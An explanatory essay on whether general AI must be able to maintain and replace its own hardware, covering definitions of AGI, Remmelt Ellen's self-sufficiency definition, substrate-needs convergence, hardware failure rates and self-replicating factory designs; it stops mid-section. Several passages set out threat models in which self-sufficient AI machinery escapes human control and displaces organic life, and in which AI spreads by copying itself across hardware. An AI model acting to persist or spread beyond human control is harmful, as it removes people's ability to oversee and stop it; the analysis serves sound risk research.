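# Does general AI require machines that can maintain and replace their own physical parts?

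## Narrow AI, general AI and the claim about self-maintenance

Artificial general intelligence (AGI, or general AI) means an AI system that can work across many domains. Narrow AI works within one domain or a fixed set of tasks. Most definitions of general AI concern what a system can do with information. Some writers on AI risk add the physical requirement that the AI, or the machinery it belongs to, can keep its own hardware running without people. On their view, a program that could reason better than every living scientist would still not be general AI if it needed technicians to replace its failed drives and miners to dig up the metals for new ones.

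Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has proposed a similar definition. According to Coinlive, he would call an AI general if it could keep civilisation going by itself, from a robot body, after all humans had vanished. He conceded that this definition is very hard to measure.

### The basic terms

The chess program Stockfish is an example of narrow AI. It plays better than any human but cannot draft an email. A chatbot that drafts emails, explains a tax form and corrects computer code has a much wider range, even where a specialist would do each job better. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework, therefore puts skill and breadth on separate scales. Stockfish is at the highest performance level in the narrow column. The ChatGPT of 2023 is in the general column at the "emerging" level,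 roughly as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. The general column covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, and neither scale measures whether a system can repair its own hardware.

People used to include more physical work in their idea of a general machine. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports that the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 a machine that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. A later test, often credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, was whether a machine could walk into a stranger's house and make coffee. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told the magazine that "AGI" caught on in the late 1990s and early 2000s among researchers who thought projects like the chess computer Deep Blue had narrowed their field.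 She said common definitions lost their link with the physical world when it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. If she is right, physical tasks were dropped at least partly because they were hard, which is a weak reason to think they have nothing to do with generality.

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" partly supports both sides. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the phrase to Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud meant systems that could replace human intelligence in almost any phase of industrial or military operations, which includes factory work. But he treated self-replicating manufacturing as a separate technology that might run entirely without people once advanced AI was added.

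The claim about self-maintenance depends on a few ideas, including the production chain, which is all the steps from raw material to working part, along with the tools and energy each step uses. The chain for a loaf of bread includes wheat, flour and dough, and also the tractor's fuel, the steel in the oven and the factory that built the oven. Computer hardware has a longer chain. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, describes part of it: mining high-purity quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching the wafers into chips with lithography machines, then constructing buildings to hold the chips and power sources to run them.

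Replacement draws on much more of that supply chain than maintenance does. A cyclist can maintain a bicycle chain by oiling it, but once the links have worn, somebody has to make a new one out of steel. A box of spares only postpones this. Cotra describes the same progression for machines, which would need upkeep, repair and, eventually, replacement of the equipment that keeps them running. Keeping a data centre running over a weekend might take little more than a backup generator, while keeping it running indefinitely also takes mines and chip factories. The claim at issue concerns the indefinite case, so self-sufficiency here means that a set of machines can operate, maintain and reproduce its own parts indefinitely with no human work.

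Copying software is also different from physical self-reproduction, though the two are easily confused. Sending a photo from one phone to another takes seconds, but a third phone would have to be manufactured. An AI model is a file, like the photo, and can spread quickly over existing hardware. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) explains the difference through the work of mathematician John von Neumann, who asked how a machine could make another machine like itself. In his scheme, one unit builds whatever a blueprint describes, another copies the blueprint without interpreting it, and a controller runs the two in order. The new machine gets its own copy of the blueprint, so it can repeat the cycle.

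Von Neumann's scheme shows that self-reproduction involves no logical paradox. However, his machine assembles parts it finds around it, and the scheme doesn't specify where those parts come from. For computer hardware, producing the parts is most of the difficulty. Cotra suggests that AI systems could at first multiply by making their code more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. She expects these efficiency gains to run out, after which growth would require building more hardware.

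### What "requires" can mean

The question "Does general AI require self-maintaining machines?" can mean at least three things, and people who answer "yes" do not always mean the same thing by it.

On the *definitional* reading, self-sufficiency is part of what "general AI" means, just as having four sides is part of what "square" means, and no experiment could show otherwise. The relevant evidence is how people use the term and whether another usage would draw a more important distinction. Current usage mostly counts against the physical condition. Morris and colleagues reviewed nine prominent formulations and concluded that most definitions concern non-physical tasks. Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, measure progress by ten cognitive faculties.

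*Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects conflicting definitions of AGI, from one that calls for embodied systems to a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft based on $100 billion in profits. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that a definition confined to cognitive tasks seems to leave out physical ones such as locomotion, and so is not really general. The objection is fair, but it is not enough to support the self-maintenance claim. One of the tests that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has proposed for AGI is to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. A machine would need a robot body to pass, but it would not need to know how to manufacture the stove or another robot. Anyone who wants the definition to include self-maintenance has to explain why the ability to handle objects is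 not enough.

General AI could also require self-maintenance in another sense, as a *precondition*, the way a fire requires oxygen to start. On this reading, no system could gain general cognition without maintaining itself. This is a claim about how minds arise, and it would be false if even one system had the full range of human cognitive abilities while running in a data centre that people maintain. Supporting it would require identifying an ability that appears only in self-maintaining systems and explaining how self-maintenance produces that ability.

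Existing models offer some evidence on this but don't settle it. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, scored GPT-5 at 57% on a scale where 100% represents the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 reached that score without maintaining its own hardware. Someone who holds the precondition reading can reply that the missing 43 points are the ones that matter, and that the model scored zero for storing new long-term memories. This reply is coherent, but it needs an explanation of why maintaining its own hardware would give a model long-term memory when better software would not. Morris and colleagues accept that a system may need a physical body to gain the knowledge behind some cognitive tasks. Even if that is true, it would not show that a robot must service its own body, because mechanics can do so.

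"Requires" also has a looser sense, as when a growing town requires a second school. The town can grow without one, but in practice growth leads to one being built. On the *outcome* reading, general cognition likewise leads in practice to self-sufficient machinery. The relevant evidence is what robots can do, what they cost compared with wages, what regulators permit, and how firms have behaved when they could automate a step. Cotra expects AI companies, chip factories and the makers of chip-factory equipment to race to automate as soon as AI systems can handle every part of their own production, because production would then be faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption inside the AI industry by more than a couple of years. Her argument about incentives is plausible, but it applies only once AI systems can already do all the work,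 so it doesn't establish whether broad cognitive ability would bring the physical skills with it.

The readings also imply different orders of events. If self-sufficiency is part of the definition, nothing counts as general AI until its machinery can sustain itself. If it is a precondition, self-maintenance comes before general cognition or develops alongside it. If it is an outcome, general cognition comes first, and for some time people still maintain the hardware of a system that is already general. An advocate of the outcome reading therefore accepts that general AI can exist before it can maintain itself, which the other two readings rule out.

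For the same reason, proving one reading does not prove the others. Fully automated mines would not show that cognition had depended on them. Proof that thought depends on self-maintenance would not show that any company will build a self-maintaining machine. A definition would not settle either question, however widely people adopted it. These readings are easy to confuse. A writer might define AGI as self-sufficient machinery, observe that AI companies are trying to build AGI, and conclude that the companies are trying to build self-sufficient machinery. The conclusion may be true, but the argument does not establish it, because "AGI" has a different meaning in the second step than in the first.

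### Capability and deployment

Suppose a model could direct the repairs at a power plant. It could use sensor readings to find a cracked turbine blade, order a new one and guide the robots that fit it. But the plant's owner leaves repairs to human engineers and uses the model to write reports. The model's capability (what it could do if used for it) includes directing repairs, but its deployment (the work it actually does) is writing reports.

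Morris and colleagues argue that definitions of AGI should depend only on capability. They say it should be enough to demonstrate that a system can do the tasks, because requiring real-world use brings in legal, social and ethical hurdles that are not technical. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) restates this position but adds that the demonstration should involve realistic tasks. The rule is reasonable for measuring a model, but a good test result does not guarantee good performance on the job. Burnell and colleagues, whose own framework consists of cognitive tests, warn that such tests cannot replace evaluating the system in its intended workflow.

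Cotra makes the opposite choice for her own milestone, a "self-sufficient AI population", meaning AI systems and infrastructure that could keep copying themselves if every human died. She also uses power plants as an example. If people were still building and maintaining the plants when they all died, the AI systems might struggle to build and deploy robots quickly enough to save the grid they run on, even if they were able to run every plant, though she adds that they might find some creative way out. Buterin's thought experiment is about capability, because it assumes the AI has a robot body.

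The claim that a general AI "can keep its own hardware going" has two possible meanings. It might mean that the system would manage if given the mines, factories and robots, which could be true of a model on a single server. Or it might mean that the system would manage with the equipment it controls now. Self-sufficiency then belongs to a whole industrial economy, and the same model could count as part of a general AI in a country with automated power plants but not in a country without them. That result is awkward for a definition of intelligence, but much less so for a milestone about danger, since what AI systems could do without people depends partly on the machinery around them.

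Some writers on AI risk treat self-sufficiency as the mark of general AI, some researchers at companies and universities define general AI by cognitive ability, and forecasters such as Cotra would rather track self-sufficiency as a separate event. A forecast of "AGI within ten years" may therefore mean software that matches people at cognitive tasks, or mines, chip factories and power stations that run without people. A reader could sensibly think the first likely and the second far-fetched. Mitchell and the computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American that this ambiguity is also a problem for law, because which systems a rule on AGI covers depends on what its drafters meant by the term.

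## The definition of general AI as machinery that needs no humans

In June 2023, Remmelt Ellen, a writer on AI risk who campaigns to restrict AI development, defined general AI as machinery that can run, maintain and rebuild itself without people. He wanted to know whether any method could stop general AI from eventually killing everyone, and he thought the question had no clear answer while researchers used "control", "general AI" and "safe" in several senses each. "AGI", for example, could mean any machine that makes accurate predictions about many complicated systems. Ellen used it to mean a whole assembly of artificial parts that keeps itself going while it senses and acts across many domains.

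### The argument in steps

His case for that choice goes roughly as follows:

1. Narrow AI is a fixed model that human engineers update and that works in a single domain, such as images or text. General AI keeps learning, works across several domains and does not need humans.
2. A company is already an artificial body, and its human workers are some of its working parts.
3. Machines can outcompete people at physical work, at mental work and at making more of the parts that do the work.
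4. Companies can therefore replace their human parts with machines, and they have started to.
5. A company or economy that automated its whole production and operation chain would no longer need humans to maintain its parts. It "would in fact be general AI".
6. General AI should therefore mean self-sufficient learning machinery.
7. Because parts wear out, machinery that maintains itself must also produce the replacements.
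8. What separates general AI from narrow AI is the capacity to operate and maintain parts out in the physical world, as well as to optimise inside simulations.

Ellen argues that machines could outperform people at all three kinds of work. In physical work, electric motors deliver power directly, and chips need no oxygen and tolerate a wider range of pressures than people do. In mental work, software can copy itself across many computers in the time it takes one person to explain something to another, although Ellen grants that brains use far less energy than current chips. In making more workers, people take decades to raise an adult, while factories can produce circuits quickly. He concedes that machines have the higher start-up cost and that humans are currently paying it. These are reasons to expect machines to do well once the equipment exists, but they do not show that a company could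 assemble all of it or would want to.

One reader objected that an automated corporation would not really be autonomous, because people have to lead a corporation. The law may well require human directors, but Ellen's condition concerns what the machinery needs to keep running, and it would not need a director whose only job was to sign the annual accounts.

### Self-sufficient, learning, machinery

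Ellen calls machinery "self-sufficient" if it needs no further contact with humans to operate and maintain its working parts. The word "further" means that humans could have built the first generation. He extends the condition to every lifeform that shares an ancestor with humans, which includes all known life. Read literally, this condition excludes a robot economy that makes its tyres from the sap of rubber trees, even if no person has ever tended the trees.

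"Learning" means that the machinery keeps rearranging its parts, both code and hardware, to get better results, and that it tracks those results across several domains. Without this condition, the definition would have very little to do with intelligence, because a factory that made all its own spare parts but repeated the same motions forever would qualify.

"Machinery" means connected parts made of hard, artificial material, such as silicon, that stay chemically stable at the temperatures and pressures people live in. Stable parts are easy to standardise, so the same code runs the same way on chips from different factories. Human tissue, by contrast, is soft and constantly reacting, and no two brains store a memory in the same way.

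Ellen writes "machinery" because he thinks "a machine" is misleading. He suggests that people tend to imagine an AI as one actor with its own abilities and preferences because their own bodies have clear boundaries. But robots can swap limbs, a model can expand onto more hardware while a brain is confined to its skull, and computers can copy what they have learned directly to one another. The boundaries between agents and the number of agents are therefore partly a matter of choice. Buterin's definition, by contrast, describes a single AI in a robot body.

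The argument seems most solid in its step from maintenance to manufacture. Every part wears out, so Ellen, like Cotra, expects maintenance to lead to replacement. He makes the machinery itself responsible for the mines, chemical plants, chip factories and assembly plants.

However, wear means only that somebody has to make new parts. A hospital maintains its scanners for decades by buying parts rather than making them. Ellen's conclusion that the machinery must make its own parts follows only if it can't buy them from people, which the word "self-sufficient" already rules out. Her step correctly spells out how much self-sufficiency involves, but it gives no independent reason to include self-sufficiency in the definition.

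### Sufficient and necessary

If Ellen is right that a fully automated economy would be general AI, then self-sufficiency is *sufficient* for generality, meaning that any learning machinery that has it is general. His definition adds that self-sufficiency is *necessary*, so nothing without it is general, however clever. The example of the automated economy can't establish that, because a sufficient condition need not be a necessary one. For example, anyone who has swum the English Channel can swim, but many people who can swim have never swum the Channel.

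To show that self-sufficiency is necessary, Ellen would have to explain why a system with very broad abilities isn't general if people maintain its hardware. He suggests a few possible explanations in his essay.

The opening contrast already describes general AI as working "without needing humans". If that phrase is part of the definition, self-sufficiency is necessary by definition, and the automated economy illustrates the definition but doesn't support it. The contrast also combines several differences, including whether the model is fixed or keeps learning, whether it depends on engineers, and whether it works in one domain or many. Most people who use the terms have only the number of domains in mind, so a reader who accepts the contrast because it sounds familiar also accepts the other differences.

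His closing statement suggests another explanation, that looking after mines and factories requires a wider range of abilities than working on a computer. It surely does, but range comes in degrees, and it is not obvious why an AI must have these particular abilities to be general. An AI that could do every human job except refining quartz would have an enormous range of abilities, but it would still not be general under Ellen's definition.

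Ellen's purpose best explains his definition. He says a good definition should cover everything relevant to the problem and leave out whatever the problem does not yet involve. He is concerned with what happens to people over decades or centuries if machinery persists without them, so self-sufficiency clearly belongs in his definition. By the same rule, an economist studying which office jobs a model can do should leave it out. The rule therefore supports having a term for self-sufficient learning machinery, but not stopping other people from using "general AI" to mean something else.

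Meeting Ellen's definition may not be sufficient for general AI either. A self-renewing production chain might consist of thousands of narrow systems that steer ore trucks, control furnaces or check wafers for defects. Ellen allows for this, because he requires only that the parts together sense and act across many domains. If the systems also kept improving their own work, the whole would meet his definition. Yet it might be unable to learn chess or follow a legal argument, and most of the cognitive definitions would not count it as general. Gubrud, too, treated self-replicating factories as a separate technology. Ellen's definition may also exclude software that the cognitive definitions count as general, such as highly capable programs running in a data centre.

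### A system or a whole economy

Ellen's example is any "corporation or economy" that fully automates, but a corporation would rarely be big enough. A chip company could automate every job on its own premises and still depend on humans indirectly, because it buys furnaces from a firm that employs people. To need no humans, the system would have to include its suppliers, their suppliers, and the mines and power stations that serve them, which together are close to an industrial economy. A system's closure is the share of its own parts, materials, energy and instructions that it can supply itself, and Ellen's definition in effect requires 100% closure.

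Under Ellen's definition, a single job can determine whether an economy counts as general AI. Suppose machines do every job except aligning the mirrors in chip-making equipment, which a human technician does. This economy is not general AI, but it becomes general AI once a robot learns to align the mirrors, even though nothing else has changed. That gives one technician far too much weight in a measure of intelligence, but not in a measure of independence from people, because the technician was the last person who could have stopped the machinery by refusing to work.

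Ellen's wording also leaves unclear whether machines must do all the work or only be able to do it. An economy that "fully automates" has put machines into every job, but his closing statement mentions only a capacity to operate and maintain parts. His argument about long-term danger seems to require that the machines do the work, since machinery that could run the mines but never does has no chance to reproduce its own parts.

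### The later definition

Two years later, in *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’*, Ellen (2025) calls "general AI" the vaguer term and writes instead about "fully autonomous AI". This is code stored in assembled hardware that keeps learning from the world, and in particular learns code that maintains its own artificial existence, even without humans or other organic life. Ellen still insists that parts wear out and must be replaced, but adds that new parts need not match old ones one for one, as long as the whole remains able to continue.

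Ellen drops the requirement of several domains and says instead that a system must have some minimum generality to be fully autonomous. He also loosens the condition about hard materials. In a footnote, he considers mirror life (organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the usual ones) and concludes that one could technically call it artificial and apply much of the same reasoning to it.

The new term avoids most of the trouble over whether general AI must be able to do without humans, because people can agree that a *fully autonomous* AI needs no humans, whatever they mean by "AGI". Even if full autonomy requires a minimum level of generality, a system could reach or exceed that level and still need technicians to look after it every day. The 2025 version is therefore compatible with general AI that people maintain, which the 2023 version ruled out.

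Ellen says that people who discuss systems that automate all jobs and could cause human extinction are talking about fully autonomous AI. This is reasonable for automating all jobs, since those jobs include mining and chip-making, but an AI could cause extinction without being fully autonomous. One that helped to release a lethal virus could still kill everyone even if it stopped working a week later for lack of electricity.

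*Limits to Control*, a forum reference page that Ellen last edited in July 2025, gives a shorter version of the definition. It defines fully autonomous AI as any assembly of artificial components that persistently learns new functions from its environment, "and thus maintains and adapts its components", with no need for organic life. The "thus" is doubtful, because a program can learn new functions while relying on technicians to repair its server. Learning may be essential for a machine to maintain itself in a changing world, but it is not enough.

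### What the definition is for

Ellen built self-sufficiency into the definition because of a theory called substrate-needs convergence, in which "substrate" means the physical material a system is made of. According to the theory, self-sufficient machinery would reshape the environment to suit its hardware, in ways that harm organic life. Machinery that keeps replacing its own parts will contain many slightly different versions of hardware and code. Some versions will happen to affect their surroundings in ways that help them last longer or multiply, and those versions will become more common. But hardware and living bodies need different conditions. For example, making chips involves melting silicon at more than 1400 °C, while people need something near room temperature. Over time, Ellen argues, the machinery's effects would push the planet outside the range in which people can survive.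 In this theory, selection can cause the drift without any plan, whereas the better-known worry is that an AI would plan to gather resources because they help with almost any goal.

Will Petillo's *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024) restates the theory as a chain of nine claims, and Ellen checked that the summary was roughly accurate. The argument starts from the limits on how well any system can sense, predict and correct its effects on the world. Because of these limits, machinery that repairs and upgrades itself will have effects it did not predict, and some of its subsystems will become more prone to grow than their designers wanted. Selection favours those subsystems, control cannot stop them, and they gradually displace the original goals. Since machines and living things need incompatible conditions, and machines have the competitive advantage, biological life eventually disappears.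 Petillo aimed only to show that the argument is plausible and took no position on whether it is true.

Readers identified the fifth claim as the one the rest depend on, and Ellen agreed. The claim is that the control an AI would need to preserve its goals against selection always exceeds the control any system could have. Petillo illustrates this with two physical examples. The atoms in a gas move chaotically, but their movements average out, so the pressure is easy to predict. When three bodies orbit one another, tiny measurement errors grow until the prediction is useless. If an AI's effects on the world are more like the orbiting bodies than the gas, the AI can't predict those effects well enough to correct them.

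The comparison makes the claim easier to understand, but it doesn't show which of the two cases applies, and Petillo says that a proof is beyond the scope of his post. When a reader asked where the proof was, Ellen answered that it might use an unfamiliar analytical language, as some famous impossibility proofs have done, and that people would first have to spend time on the shape of the argument. He listed what they should examine: how much the parts of such machinery must change, how those changes alter what the parts do, and how the reach of selection compares with the reach of control. This is a reasonable research plan, but it leaves the claim unproven. A claim about every possible system needs a proof, because one system with adequate control would refute it.

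The main objection in the comments was that small errors do not have to pile up. People already run complicated systems with very low failure rates by adding backups and staying well within safe limits, and a more intelligent system should be better at this. Petillo accepted that his conclusion fails if the objection is right. But he pointed out that a superintelligence would be managing effects on the scale of the whole world, and that machines would lack one reason people have for restraint, which is that people die if they ruin the living environment. Ellen replied that backups work well in aircraft because the software is not constantly changing, whereas machinery that keeps learning has no fixed original to compare itself with. Extra intelligence also comes with extra components that can interact in unexpected ways. This is a good reason to think that self-modifying machinery would be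 harder to control than an aircraft, but it does not show that control would be impossible.

A similar dispute followed the 2025 essay *Deconfusing AI and evolution*, which argues that any controller able to keep up with a fully autonomous AI would also have to be fully autonomous, and would then need its own controller, and so on without end. One reader proposed a way out in the comments, in which a central AI would keep many redundant copies of its goals, never change them, and direct a large number of simpler machines that do the adapting. A reader also questioned whether a single entity could evolve at all. Ellen answered that even a single superintelligence is a changing population of parts, since its hardware wears out and something has to reproduce it. This explains why copying has to happen, but not why it would corrupt a well-protected set of goals faster than the system could repair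 them. Ellen accepts that a single flipped bit is easy to correct against a stored original, but he is concerned about errors that no stored original would reveal, such as code that behaves well until an unusual situation triggers it.

The timescale is just as uncertain. One commenter expected selection pressure to be so weak, and the AI so good at limiting errors, that the effect might not be measurable before the sun dies. *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'* estimates at most hundreds of years, because machines copy code in milliseconds and could reproduce hardware within weeks, but Ellen says he can't calculate actual rates. He does extrapolate that if technology's energy use keeps following the curve of the past thousand years, waste heat would make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in under 400 years. But growth in energy use could stop for many reasons, and the extrapolation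 doesn't estimate how fast selection would work among machine parts.

### The theory without the definition

Not everyone who takes substrate-needs convergence seriously defines general AI as Ellen did in 2023. Ellen calls Forrest Landry his mentor and credits him with the technical reasoning. But in a recorded conversation in March 2023, Landry defined general AI by the range of domains a system can work in, and he described OpenAI's GPT-4 as general in that sense. In June, Ellen placed GPT-4 in a fuzzy gap between narrow and general AI. He wrote that it was no longer narrow because it could take in images and respond in language.

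The gap is hard to reconcile with Ellen's own definition. GPT-4 could not maintain any of its hardware, so it was no closer to general AI than Stockfish by the self-sufficiency test. It looks like an intermediate case only if the number of domains a system can handle matters by itself, which is Landry's criterion.

Petillo attaches the physical condition to a different term, artificial superintelligence, which he describes as an AI powerful enough to shape world events and to maintain itself. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to a series of posts on the theory, uses "AGI" but adds that the theory focuses on systems comprehensive enough to form fully self-sufficient machine ecosystems. That qualification would be unnecessary if AGI were self-sufficient by definition. The same condition has thus appeared under the names general AI, superintelligence and fully autonomous AI, in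 much the same theory each time.

One of Ellen's most persistent critics also managed without Ellen's definition. This commenter believed that AI already had general intelligence. He agreed that the physical needs of machines would exert real pressure on how they develop, but doubted that this pressure was irresistible. Parents train small children to use a toilet, he argued, and most Hindus in India have refused for centuries to eat cows that could have fed them, so perhaps an AI could have an instinct against pollution and a society of AIs could have a culture of restraint. Ellen rejected both comparisons because children depend on the adults who teach them and cows need almost the same environment as people, whereas self-sufficient machinery would neither depend on humans nor need a similar environment. They were able to have this argument while disagreeing about whether general AI existed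 yet. At one point Ellen asked the commenter to replace "the first AIs" with "the first self-sufficient learning machinery" to reduce ambiguity, and the argument still made sense with the longer phrase.

The choice of term matters more when the theory is used to give advice. *Substrate Needs Convergence* concludes that the only way to be safe from AGI is not to build it. If the theory is right, that conclusion follows for self-sufficient machinery, but not for an AI that matches people at every cognitive task while people still run the chip factories. In that case people decide which chips go into production, and a design spreads because customers buy it. The warning extends to this kind of AI only if broad cognitive ability would lead in practice to self-sufficient machinery, which is the outcome reading of "requires".

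Ellen's account of companies replacing their workers is an argument for exactly that. But he does not expect anything like fully autonomous AI in the next few years, because getting machines to work by themselves takes a lot of tinkering, at first by human workers. In a footnote, he also cites Igor Krawczuk's argument that it may never arrive. Krawczuk reasons that the supply chains would cost too much to build and run, and that a company can't lay off its machines in a recession, whereas people heal by themselves, find their own food and cope with surprises. Companies would therefore keep people wherever adaptability matters, and use AI to monitor and direct them and to make their work less skilled. Ellen calls the argument interesting and does not rebut it. If Krawczuk is right, companies could have very broadly capable AI for a long time and still be paying people to maintain it.

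## What it takes for machines to replace all their own parts

Krawczuk's doubts about cost depend on how fast hardware fails and how much industry is needed to make more. The failure rate is easier to quantify.

### How fast unreplaced hardware runs out

Suppose a data centre starts with N identical parts and nobody replaces the ones that fail. If every working part has the same chance of failing in any year, and r is the yearly failure rate, the number still working after t years is

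N·e^(−rt)

where e is about 2.718. The data centre loses the most parts in its first year, because that is when it has the most to lose.

Some hardware can run for years with few failures. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults, cites data from the Chinese company Alibaba showing that 0.057% of the links between its servers and their nearest network switches fail each month, or about 0.7% a year. At that rate, about 97% of the links would still work after five years without repairs, and about 93% after ten.

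The rate for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, is harder to estimate because an interruption often leaves the hardware usable. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers on a training job with about 32,000 GPUs. The job still kept 95% to 97% of its training time, partly because automatic systems handled many of the faults. If each interruption had destroyed a server, more than half of the servers would have been lost within a year.

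A permanent failure rate of 9% a year is therefore only an illustration. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have about 6,400 left after five years, 4,100 after ten and 110 after fifty. The real decline could be faster, since the calculation uses the same failure rate for old and new parts. Parts also depend on each other. If a server needs all eight of its GPUs, and each fails at 9% a year, fewer than half of the servers would still work after a year.

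Spare parts delay the decline. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025), which draws on two and a half years of error records from a large computing system called Delta, projects that bigger systems would need 5% to 20% extra capacity to cope with GPU failures. With no repairs or restocking, a 20% reserve would last a little over two years at the illustrative rate, and one spare for every GPU would last about eleven years if the spares did not deteriorate on the shelf. Once the spares ran out, the number of working GPUs would fall along the same curve.

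### From spare parts back to mines

Once the spare parts run out, the machines have to make new ones, which is Ellen's step from upkeep to manufacture. The chip factory's pumps, lasers and robot arms also wear out, as does the equipment in the factories and power stations that supply it.

*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) lists 21 technologies that an AI would need to survive physically without people. They include repair, spare parts, raw materials and power, as well as less obvious needs such as predicting when hardware will fail and protecting it from weather and animals. The list also includes abilities that have little to do with factories, such as learning in unfamiliar conditions and communicating with other machines.

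Yamakawa compiled the list from conversations with ChatGPT and his own knowledge, then asked several language models to rate how hard each technology would be. He concludes that complete self-sustainability could take more than a century at current levels of technology, though human help could shorten that considerably. The list is a useful inventory, but the ratings are weak evidence because they are rough estimates from language models, unsupported by engineering analysis.

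Machines that make parts are themselves made of parts, which also have to be manufactured. Freitas and Zachary (1981), an engineer and a management researcher who worked on designs for a self-copying lunar factory, give a condition for when the list of parts ends. It ends if making the parts in the original system requires, on average, fewer than one new part for each, counting only parts not already on the list. If the average is one or more, the list never ends. For example, if 1,000 parts add 500 new ones, those add 250 more, and so on, the total approaches 2,000. With an average of 0.9 instead of 0.5, it approaches 10,000.

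Human industry shows that the list of machines needed can be finite, because the economy already makes all the machines that make its other machines. But that economy includes people, and replacing them would add robots to the list, along with whatever it takes to make the robots. Freitas and Zachary say that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy is unknown. It could be the size of a town or close to the size of world industry, which would greatly affect whether anyone would build it.

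### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

Von Neumann had to deal with an apparent problem with self-copying machines. Such a machine needs a description of itself, but the description is part of the machine. A complete description would then have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, without end.

His way out lies in the order in which the constructor (the unit that builds), the copier and the controller use the stored description:

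1. The controller gives the description to the constructor.
2. The constructor reads the description as instructions. It gathers parts and builds a new constructor, copier and controller. The new machine's memory is still empty.
3. The controller gives the same description to the copier, which duplicates it symbol by symbol without carrying it out.
4. The controller puts the duplicate into the new machine's memory and switches the new machine on.

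The description avoids the endless regress because it covers only the machinery, not itself. The copier duplicates the description, so the machine uses it twice, once as instructions for building the offspring and once as something to copy. Without the copy, the offspring would have no instructions and could not reproduce. Copying alone would produce a second set of plans but no second machine. Living cells also use their DNA in both ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it before they divide.

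A machine could do without a stored description. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the published record of a 1980 summer study, describes later work by Richard Laing, a member of the study team, in which one machine could inspect a second machine part by part and build a duplicate from what it found. Von Neumann's method was therefore one of several that could work.

He described the physical version of his machine only informally. It moves about in a "sea" of spare parts, picks one up, checks whether it is the right one, and throws it back if not. His proof is about a different version, on a grid of squares that can each be in one of 29 states. "Building" a machine on the grid means changing the states of squares, so the proof shows that self-reproduction is logically possible but doesn't cover physical steps such as melting metal or purifying silicon.

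Von Neumann knew that ready-made parts could make self-reproduction trivial. The NASA team gave the example of a robot that only has to insert a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot. The first robot has in a sense reproduced, but nearly all the difficulty lay in making a robot that lacked only a fuse. Any claim that a machine can copy itself therefore depends on which parts someone else has already made.

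### Closure and the lunar factory

Ellery, in *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?*, describes a machine that could make any physical product, including itself, if it had a suitable program, raw materials and energy. The NASA team had asked whether a factory on the Moon could supply all three for itself, and divided closure into three kinds:

- *Matter closure* means that the factory can obtain and shape all the materials in its own parts.
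- *Energy closure* means that it can generate enough power, in a usable form, to build a copy.
- *Information closure* means that it can direct every process involved.

The factory would also have to make enough of each part, fast enough. A factory that can make every type of bearing it uses will still fail if they wear out faster than it can replace them.

The proposed factory would begin as a 100-tonne "seed" landed on the Moon. Robots would melt lunar soil into a basalt floor, dig more soil from a pit around the site and deliver it to a chemical plant. Other machines would turn the extracted materials into parts and assemble them under a roof of solar cells. After a year of setting up, the seed would make 100 tonnes of its own components a year. If all of these were used to build more factories, the number of factories would double every year, reaching 512 in the tenth working year.

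The team estimated that a seed would need about 1.7 megawatts of power. Describing the whole system would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a cheap memory card, so storing the plans is no longer much of an obstacle. In later slides, Ellery defines information closure as having enough capacity to store and process the system's specification, and suggests saving information by reusing parts, such as electric motors that double as flywheels to store energy. The NASA definition is harder to meet because it includes control, and a factory could hold perfect drawings of a furnace but have no way to respond when its lining cracked.

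For matter, the team calculated how much soil the factory would have to process. The amount for a given element, per kilogram of finished machinery, is

R = O / (E × I)

where O is the element's share of the machinery by mass, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction of it that the chemical plant recovers. The team set E at 0.93. Iron makes up about 13% of the soil on the Moon's dark plains, so if half of the machinery were iron, the plant would need about 4 kg of soil per kilogram of machinery. Copper makes up only about 14 parts per million. If 1% of the machinery were copper, the plant would need about 750 kg. The same soil can yield several elements in turn, so the element that takes the most soil sets the total.

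The team applied this method to three mixtures of materials:

| Mixture of materials | Elements | Soil per kg of product for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| Materials used by US industry, 1972–76 | 84 | 2,984 kg |
| Average US consumption of non-fuel materials, 1968 | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| Design for the lunar factory | 18 | 45 kg |

All three pass 90% closure with only 2 to 14 kg of soil. The last few percent are by far the hardest to achieve, so the team suggested that a factory might do better to make 90% to 95% of its own mass and import the rest. Engineers sometimes call such imports "vitamin parts", because a factory needs only small amounts of them but cannot reproduce without them.

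These calculations cover only chemical elements, and turning silicon, copper and tungsten into a working chip takes many more steps. The team also presented the design as a proof of principle and called its numbers crude. It chose 100 tonnes partly because four Apollo missions could have delivered roughly that much, and its component estimates added up to between 63 and 146 tonnes. The figure of 90% to 96% closure in the same report came from earlier studies of space factories that did not copy themselves. The study therefore gives good reason to think that self-copying factories break no law of physics or logic, but much less reason to trust any particular estimate of their size or speed.

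### Later designs

More recent designs need less equipment at the start, but they handle chips in very different ways.

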